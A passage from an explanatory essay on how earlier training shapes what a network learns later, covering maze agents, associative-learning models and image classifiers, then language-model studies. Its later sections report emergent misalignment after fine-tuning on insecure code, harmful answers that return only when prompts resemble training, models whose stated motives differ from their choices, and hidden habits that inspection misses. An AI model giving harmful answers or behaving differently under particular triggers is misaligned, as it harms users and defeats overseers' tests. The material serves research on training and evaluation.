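Training on a first goal can still affect an agent's preferences after it is trained on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses, whereas an agent trained only on the red cross had no strong preference for blue things or diamonds.

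Across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared those whose first goal had a certain feature with those whose training differed only in that feature. Features found only in the first goal kept much of their value after the second stage. Agents trained on more features also went after more of the test objects.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up valuing red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent that had started with the red cross did. The order of the goals could change an agent's preferences considerably when they shared a feature, but it made little difference when they had nothing in common.

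The learning curves fit this pattern. Many agents did worse for a while when the goal changed, then recovered quickly. Others did no worse, because the new goal had a feature they were already pursuing. They succeeded from the start of the second stage, so training gave them little incentive to learn about the other feature.

Something similar may happen in language models, which developers also train in stages. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that training on example answers generally sets the values a model expresses, and that later training on preferences between answers rarely changes them. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models that matched in ability, refusals and instruction-following diverged after identical further training. The difference came from a late part of their earlier training, and the usual tests had not detected it.

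### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young also wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, without running the agent. They call their method latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list *φ* of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has 1 for red, 1 for cross and 0 for everything else.
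2. Describe the agent by ten numbers *w*, called latent variables because nobody observes them directly.
3. Calculate the object's value as *v* = *φ* · *Sw*. The saliency matrix *S* is a ten-by-ten table of numbers that turns *w* into a value for each feature, and *φ* picks out the object's colour and shape and adds their values.
4. Turn the value into behaviour. If the maze contains only this object, the probability that the agent reaches it is *p* = *e*^*v* ÷ (1 + *e*^*v*), which is one half when *v* is 0 and rises towards 1 as *v* increases.
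5. Change *w* in small steps that make reaching the training goal more likely.
6. If there is a second stage, begin it with the *w* left by the first.

Left alone, step 5 would raise the goal's value forever. The researchers therefore add a term that favours uncertainty, with a strength *τ*. Each step then changes *w* by an amount proportional to

(1 − *τv*) *p*(1 − *p*) *S*ᵀ*φ*,

where *S*ᵀ is *S* with its rows and columns swapped. The last part, *S*ᵀ*φ*, gives the direction of the change. The other parts set its size and whether it goes forwards or backwards along that direction. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is always positive, *v* rises while it is below 1/*τ*, and learning stops when it gets there.

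The researchers fitted *S*, *τ* and a common starting value for *w* to the behaviour of all 298 agents, using 57 parameters in total. The fitted *τ* was 0.698, which gives a target value of about 1.43. At that value, the model predicts that an agent will reach a lone goal about 81 per cent of the time.

### A red cross, then a black cross

A small example with invented numbers shows how one goal affects the next. Suppose *S* is diagonal (zero except for one number per feature), so that each feature has its own latent variable. This number is 2 for every shape and 1 for every colour, *w* starts at zero, and the target 1/*τ* is 1.

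For a red cross, the entries of *S*ᵀ*φ* are 1 for red and 2 for cross, so training moves the latent variable for red by some amount *a* and the one for cross by 2*a*. The object's value is then 1 × *a* + 2 × 2*a* = 5*a*, which reaches the target of 1 when *a* is 0.2. Red contributes 0.2 of that value and cross contributes 0.8.

The agent then begins training on a black cross. Its shape already gives this object a value of 0.8, so only 0.2 is missing. Solving 5*a* = 0.2 gives *a* = 0.04, so black gains 0.04 and cross gains 0.16.

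| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Black cross | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

Black gets a fifth of the value it would have had without the earlier training. Red keeps its 0.2 because no red object appears in the second stage. The red cross now has a total value of 1.16, and the black cross has only 1. In a maze with both, this agent should slightly prefer the red cross, its old goal, although its latest training rewarded only the black one.

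Brown and Young describe the process geometrically. Every setting of *w* that gives the red cross a value of 1 satisfies *w*(red) + 2*w*(cross) = 1. These settings form a line with two latent variables, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with ten. Training moves *w* along the direction *S*ᵀ*φ*, which is at right angles to the hyperplane, so *w* ends at the nearest point that meets the target, called its projection.

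In the example, training moves *w* from zero to 0.2 for red and 0.4 for cross, a distance of about 0.45. Setting cross to 0.5 and leaving red at zero would earn the same reward, but that point is slightly further from the start, at a distance of 0.5. The reward determines the hyperplane, and the starting point and *S* determine where on it the agent ends up. Training on a second goal then projects *w* onto a second hyperplane. The order of the goals makes no difference if they share no feature and *S* is diagonal, because their hyperplanes are then at right angles. If the goals share a feature, the order matters, as it did for the real agents.

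A distractor changes the direction of learning. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red diamond, and all values start at zero, so the model gives equal chances to the cross, the diamond and neither. The update raises the value of cross and lowers the value of diamond. Both objects are red, so the decrease from the diamond partly cancels the increase from the cross, and the value of red rises only half as much as it would if only the goal were red.

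### How close this comes to blocking

Brown and Young say that models of associative learning partly inspired their method, and they cite Rescorla's 1972 work. They also note that it strongly resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule and predicts blocking and overshadowing. They do not match the two formulas term by term, but the algebra is short. If *S* is diagonal and *s* is its entry for some feature, the value of that feature changes at each step in proportion to

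*s*² × *τp*(1 − *p*) × (1/*τ* − *v*).

In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*), the salience *α* corresponds to the square of the entry in *S*, *λ* to the target 1/*τ*, and Σ*V* to the goal's value *v*, which is the sum of the values of its features. The remaining factor, *τp*(1 − *p*), corresponds to *β*. It varies during training but is the same for both features of the goal, so it affects how fast they gain value but not how that value is divided between them.

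In the worked example, shape has four times the salience of colour, so the value of the red cross splits into 0.8 for cross and 0.2 for red, the same split as the pigeon's green triangle. This split is overshadowing, and the small value of black after earlier training with a red cross is blocking. Blocking is only partial because the first stage left cross at 0.8 instead of 1. Every shape in the maze has some colour, which takes a share of the value, whereas Kamin could train his rats on the noise alone. The closest match in his experiments is the group of rats that had only four trials with the noise before he added the light.

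The numbers the researchers fitted to real agents give a similar result. The diagonal entries of the matrix *SS*ᵀ serve as the saliences. The table leaves out features that never appeared in a goal.

| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The shape is stronger than the colour in 10 of the 12 goals, all except the red diamond and the blue diamond. Red and blue are about equally strong, which supports the decision to leave out blue second goals.

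The entries off the diagonal show how training on one feature affects another. Training on a diamond raises the value of a filled circle, which was never any agent's goal, and lowers the value of a ring. Brown and Young call this feature confusion. At 16 by 16 pixels, a diamond and a filled circle may look alike to the network.

We can use the whole matrix to recalculate what happens when an agent is trained on the red diamond and then the red cross, assuming that *w* starts at zero and that each stage reaches its target. An agent trained only on the red cross would get 67 per cent of the goal's value from its shape and 33 per cent from its colour. An agent trained on the red diamond first would get only 25 per cent from the cross's shape and 75 per cent from its colour. The real agent's preferences shifted in the same direction.

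These values are all inferred from behaviour, and the network could produce them in some other way. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which Brown and Young cite as a parallel, offers a possible mechanism. A network learns from its errors. If it learns one feature faster than the others, it can soon get the training examples right using that feature alone, and too little error remains for it to learn the rest. In one demonstration, a small shift in the training points allowed a network to separate two classes by horizontal position. It then ignored vertical position, which it had used before the shift.

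### How well the model predicts preferences

To find out which parts of the model matter, the researchers compared it with simpler or different versions. The numbers below measure the distance between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is a perfect match. For the last column, a harder test, they fitted each version to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict the choices of agents trained in two.

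| Version | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds combinations of features, but no confusion | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No feature confusion | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Ignores all but the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage made the predictions much worse, so the earlier goal clearly mattered. But ignoring which goal came first made them almost no worse when the researchers fitted the model to all the agents. Brown and Young conclude that order has real effects but accounts for little of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not capture those effects fully.

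The design of the experiment helps to explain this. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common and 8 were trained on the same goal twice. Order should make little or no difference to these 56 agents. The effect of order can be small even when the goals share a feature. In the worked example, training on both crosses at once would give red and black 0.11 each and cross 0.89, fairly close to the results of training in sequence.

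Order mattered slightly more on the harder test. With only one stage of training, the full model, the version that ignores order and the version that ignores all but the last stage should be identical. The differences in their scores on two-stage agents must therefore come mainly from how they treat the earlier goal. Ignoring order raised the error by about 9 per cent.

Adding a separate value for each combination of features improved the predictions of the version without feature confusion, from 0.177 to 0.161. Some agents may therefore have learned configurally, valuing a red cross more or less than the sum of their values for red and for cross. Feature confusion improved the predictions more, and the researchers did not test a version with both.

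When the researchers left out near-ties and counted only the runs in which an agent reached one of the two objects, the full model correctly predicted the preferred object from the agent's training history in 79 per cent of pairs. Scores based on an agent's own choices in other pairs were more accurate, at about 90 per cent.

### Colour in one maze, shape in another

Brown and Young's agents usually went by shape, but the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line seemed to go by colour. Brown and Young cite earlier findings that convolutional networks, the kind used in these mazes, tend to classify images by shape.

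But such networks do not always favour shape. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of network to classify symbols on a black background when colour, shape and other features each gave the right answer. All three relied overwhelmingly on colour, and the results varied little across ten random starts. They attribute this to colour being simpler to describe, so that far more settings of a network's weights use colour than shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that the favoured feature depends on the subject matter. Networks relied mostly on shape when trained on ordinary images, on colour when trained on medical images, and on texture when trained on remote-sensing images.

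The two mazes differed in several ways that could matter, including the size of the objects. In the largest of the original yellow-line mazes, an object covered at most about four pixels after the game shrank the picture, so little of its shape was visible. Brown and Young drew every object at 16 by 16 pixels. But most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents also preferred the gem in a small maze where shapes were clearly visible, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

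The choice of colours may explain more. The yellow gem matched the trained line in both of its colour channels, while the red line matched it in only one. In Brown and Young's maze, red, blue and green each used only one channel, so no test object had this advantage. But Scimeca and colleagues used red, green, blue and white, and their networks still preferred colour.

The background could account for that result. Brown and Young's walls were black, so the floor must have been lighter. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, and an agent could recognise the shape whatever its colour, whereas on a black background the two crosses would have no channel in common. This is speculation, and the original yellow-line mazes are harder to classify because their backgrounds were textured.

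The shapes also differed. In Brown and Young's maze, a cross outweighed red but a diamond did not, so a thin line may be a weak shape for these networks. The two groups also used different network designs, though both trained them with the PPO algorithm. Brown and Young used only one design and one algorithm, and they expect the relative strength of shape and colour to depend on the type of network.

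The length of training could matter too. Every stage lasted 3 million steps, and Brown and Young mention research suggesting that much longer training might weaken the influence of salience and earlier goals. In their model, though, further training on a goal has no effect once the goal's value has reached the target. Longer second stages would test that prediction. To find out why the two mazes gave different results, researchers could train Brown and Young's agents on yellow objects, then change the floor, the shapes and the network one at a time, with many seeds for each.

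## Image and language models whose training fits two rules

The maze agents learned from reward, but image classifiers usually learn from labelled examples. The network receives a picture and gives each possible label a probability, and a training program changes its weights to make the correct label more probable. If every picture labelled "A" shows a red triangle and every picture labelled "B" shows a blue circle, the network, like the pigeon, can be right every time by using colour alone or shape alone.

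### Colour, shape and texture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied which of two correlated features a network learns. They used 100,000 simple images, each showing one object in one of ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. For some training sets, they chose images so that two of these features always went together. Every triangle might be red, for example, and every trapezoid orange. Either feature was then enough to predict the label, and the third was irrelevant.

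After this training, they looked for each feature inside the network instead of running a split test. They froze the network's weights, recorded the activity in its upper layers, and trained a simple linear classifier to identify the object's colour, shape or texture from that activity. A feature is decodable to the extent that this classifier succeeds.

In each pair, one feature was always much more decodable than the other. Colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, in both of Hermann and Lampinen's network designs. The order was the same in untrained networks, whose weights were still random, which offers a way to measure salience separately, before any learning. But they tested only two pairs of features on images, and random guessing would get both pairs right a quarter of the time.

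Training sometimes made the feature the network relied on less harder to decode than it was before training. When colour and shape were correlated, some layers of one network lost information about shape. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an overshadowed feature gains little strength but doesn't lose any. The finding is compatible with the rule because a network's activity can carry information about shape that doesn't affect its answer, just as a pigeon can see a triangle without pecking at it.

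Hermann and Lampinen ran something closer to a split test on a task without images. Each input was a row of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature, which a network can find by multiplying each digit by a weight and adding the results. The other 16 contained a hard feature that depended on combinations of digits, like the problem Born and colleagues set their pigeons. The hard feature matched the correct label 90 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. They then tested the network's use of each feature on inputs where the other was uninformative.

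When the easy feature matched the label 80 per cent of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one, even though the two features did not always coincide and the training favoured the hard one. There were only 256 training examples, so the network may have memorised some of those in which the easy feature did not match the label.

### Conflict tests and suppression tests

Later work supports this general finding. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a paper on image networks, summarises earlier evidence that networks rely on simple features even when more complex ones are more informative. Researchers still disagree about which features matter most in ordinary photographs, partly because their tests measure different things.

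In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, more often labelled the pictures by texture, while people more often labelled them by shape. This conflict test has the same weakness as the one with mixed red and blue seeds. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a network may still encode shape in its middle layers when texture decides its answer. The result also depends on how recognisable each feature is and which labels the researchers count.

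Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one feature at a time to measure how much the networks depended on it, which is closer to Reynolds's definition of attention. They found no built-in preference for texture. The networks depended heavily on local shape (the shapes of small parts of the picture), though newer training methods reduced this dependence. But blurring a picture to suppress texture may leave some of the texture behind and may also damage the shape.

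A network could therefore favour texture in a conflict test and still depend mostly on shape when the two agree. A *shortcut* usually means a feature that works in training but fails elsewhere, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed formal definition. The paper's own definition relies on conflicting examples, such as a handwritten digit in a colour that normally goes with a different digit. A researcher who tested the network by suppressing features might classify it differently.

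### Old bird names and insecure code

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, usually requests with suitable answers. These examples may fit both a narrow rule about one task and a broad rule about how to answer any request.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite a model that answered as if it lived in the nineteenth century after training on outdated bird names. Its training fits both a narrow rule, to use old names for birds, and a broad one, to answer like somebody who lived when those names were current. A question about something other than birds serves as a split test because the two rules lead to different answers. Ye and colleagues found that researchers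 could predict such side effects from the data in only 63 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent by chance.

In the best-known case, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on requests for help with programming. Every answer in the training data contained insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The models then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

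Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced it, while training on good advice about the same subjects did not. Some experiments used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received higher scores for inaccurate ones. A score contains much less information than a written example, but this training still led to broadly harmful answers. They suggest that the training may draw on a representation the model already has.

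The last step of Fodor's argument applies here. A model that gave bad advice only about cars would have scored the same in training, so an explanation of why the model learned the broad rule must include what it was like before the training.

### The same code, on request

Betley and colleagues used two controls. In one, the requests were the same but the answers contained secure code. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. The table shows how three possible rules fit each set of examples.

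| Training examples | Write insecure code | Try to harm the user | Do what the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, insecure code | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Request for insecure code, insecure code | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Ordinary request, secure code | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

The training sets in the first two rows contain the same code but differ in how the model can interpret it. If insecure code alone caused the harmful answers, both sets should have caused them, but on the standard test questions only models trained on the first set became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request lets the model explain the insecure code without assuming bad intentions.

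The second set adds an innocent explanation for the code, which is that the assistant is doing what the user asked. That already describes the model, because its developers trained it to do what users ask. Bad intentions are still possible, since an assistant that wanted to do harm would also have supplied the code. Training on this set may work somewhat like blocking. If the model's existing habit already makes the requested code fairly probable, training has less error to correct and is less likely to change the model in other ways. But nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same.

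Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the test, telling the model in wording that resembled the training requests that the answer was for a class and served legitimate purposes. On average, 7.1 per cent of the answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, were now harmful. The rate for GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, was only 0.3 per cent. Copies of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers with the same wording.

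In GPT-4.1, then, the legitimate purpose had not completely prevented the broad learning, some of which had become tied to the wording of the requests. Every example in that set mentioned a legitimate purpose, so the examples fit both a rule that applied everywhere and a rule that applied only to requests that mentioned one.

### When the training context returns

Developers have tried to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing harmless examples into training or adding a second stage of harmless training. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated harmful answers in a model trained on insecure code.

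Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that such models can look repaired on standard questions. But harmful answers returned when the questions resembled the original training, for instance by requesting answers formatted as computer code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 per cent insecure code gave harmful answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in the standard test and 22.3 per cent of the time with the code format. The effect was much smaller after a second stage of training on 10,000 harmless examples, when the rate with the code format was 0.41 per cent, about ten times the rate without it.

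Experiments with animals suggest why harmless examples might hide a habit without removing it. Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons learned that food depended on a tone, but only if their training included periods of silence without food. Similarly, harmless conversations may teach a model to give harmful answers only when code is present. A model that has learned this distinction and one that has lost the habit will give the same answers until a conversation includes code.

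The feature that brings a habit back may also be hard to guess. Another remedy is to add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, in the hope that the model will not behave that way without it. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions with similar wording could later bring the behaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. Someone guessing which feature of the instruction mattered would probably think of its meaning first, but its wording also partly controlled the behaviour.

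No finite set of split tests can exclude every other rule, for the reason Goodman gave in his argument about "grue". A model that misbehaves only when some feature is present will pass every test that lacks the feature. A test that includes the feature can still miss a rare behaviour. If each answer independently has a 0.41 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that 100 answers include no harmful ones is 0.9959¹⁰⁰, or about 66 per cent.

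Rules tied to the training context are a more realistic worry than "grue", because the code context was present throughout the harmful training. A tester can therefore start with tests that resemble the training examples and gradually make them less similar. This is harder when the training data came from many sources and nobody knows which examples caused the harm.

Testers also cannot safely assume that a result between two tested points will lie between the results at those points. On some questions, GPT-4o gave fewer harmful answers after training with a larger share of insecure code, although the average rate of harmful answers across all questions rose.

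### Ship dispatchers with two possible motives

An ordinary language model's earlier training is too large for anyone to list its features, so it is hard to compare the model with Kamin's rats. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reduced this problem by inventing a world that their models had never read about. In it, a dispatcher chooses one of five ships for a trading run, and may either aim for the highest profit or follow a seven-rule charter.

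The experiment had three main steps:

1. Train one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Each copy of GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, received 190 million tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. After some general training in following instructions, fine-tune both copies on 8,192 choices in which the charter and profit favour the same ship.
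3. Test both copies on choices in which the charter and profit favour different ships.

The model trained on the charter documents followed the charter in 90 per cent of the tests, and the model trained on the profit documents chose the most profitable ship in 92 per cent. Both had received the same ambiguous examples in the second step, so their earlier training must have caused the difference. Vom Saal's pigeons likewise relied less on sound if they had already learned to use colour.

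Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the ambiguous choices, or 2 per cent, with choices that favoured the other motive. The first model then followed the charter in only 13 per cent of the tests, and the second chose the most profitable ship in only 46 per cent. So few examples could have such a large effect because the remaining choices fit both motives, so they were still correct after the model had switched from one to the other. The few levels with a moved coin had a similar effect on Langosco and colleagues' agents.

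An experimenter can ask a language model, but not a pigeon, about its motives. When Baines and colleagues asked, the model that followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the one that followed it 13 per cent of the time gave similar answers. Both knew the charter and endorsed it at similar rates. In another experiment, a model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then chose the profitable ship anyway. The models' statements about their motives were therefore a poor guide to which motive controlled their choices.

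The experiment also tested whether the models would follow rules that their fine-tuning had not demonstrated. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on choices that demonstrated five of the seven rules. After reading about all seven, it followed the other two in 53 per cent of the relevant tests, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had read unrelated documents. For a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The models had learned more than the five demonstrated rules, but they were far from following the whole charter.

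### Looking inside the network

Researchers can record all the activity inside a network and change any part of it, which they can't do with a pigeon. Wang and colleagues used this to look for what models had learned from fine-tuning on insecure code and bad advice. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent GPT-4o's activity in terms of 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for features that had become more active after the fine-tuning, and turned these up or down.

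In ordinary documents, the feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up in the original model produced harmful answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any unaffected one.

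The feature sometimes revealed a change that the test questions missed. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model gave no harmful answers in the tests. Similarly, Kendall and Mills's pigeons had learned something about a form even though they rarely pecked at it.

This is good evidence that the training had strengthened something broader than a habit of writing insecure code. One feature doesn't account for everything the models learned, since nine others also affected the harmful answers and different training sets activated them in different proportions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew which behaviour to look for, could measure it easily, and were comparing models before and after brief training on a narrow subject.

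The largest pattern of activity may be misleading when there is no known behaviour to guide the search. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report both an easy feature and a hard one perfectly on new inputs. The easy feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variation in activity just before the output, and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Someone who looked only at the largest patterns might conclude that the network had barely learned the hard feature. The difference was smaller when the network was trained on the hard feature first.

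A pattern of activity can also predict which rule a network follows without helping the network apply that rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* reports on 270 small networks that learned to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training strings. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. The table also includes a third rule, which accepts any string that begins with an opening bracket.

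| String | In training? | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| (() | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| )( | No | Accept | Reject | Reject |
|)( | No | Accept | Reject | Accept |

All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the trained kind. On strings that separated the rules, most followed either counting or nesting, depending on the number of layers, the training settings and the random seed. A small group followed the first-bracket rule, which does not fit the training, so a list of the rules that do would have missed it. Since these networks were also accurate on familiar strings, they must have used something better there. The researchers suspect that the first-bracket rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar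 strings.

The researchers then examined attention heads, the parts of these networks that determine how strongly each position in a string affects the calculation. Some heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, so the researchers could often predict a network's choice without a split test. But when they disabled the heads, they found that some had been making the network less likely to follow the nesting rule. The heads were a useful sign of what a network had learned, but they did not always help produce its answer. The researchers had needed split tests on many networks to discover that the heads were a sign at all.

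The training method can also affect how well inspection works. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models harmless habits, such as favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Four inspection techniques still varied greatly in how well they revealed the habit. It was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's normal later training than when they added it in a separate stage at the end. Inspection may therefore work less well on habits that models pick up during ordinary training than on those that researchers add afterwards to test inspection techniques.
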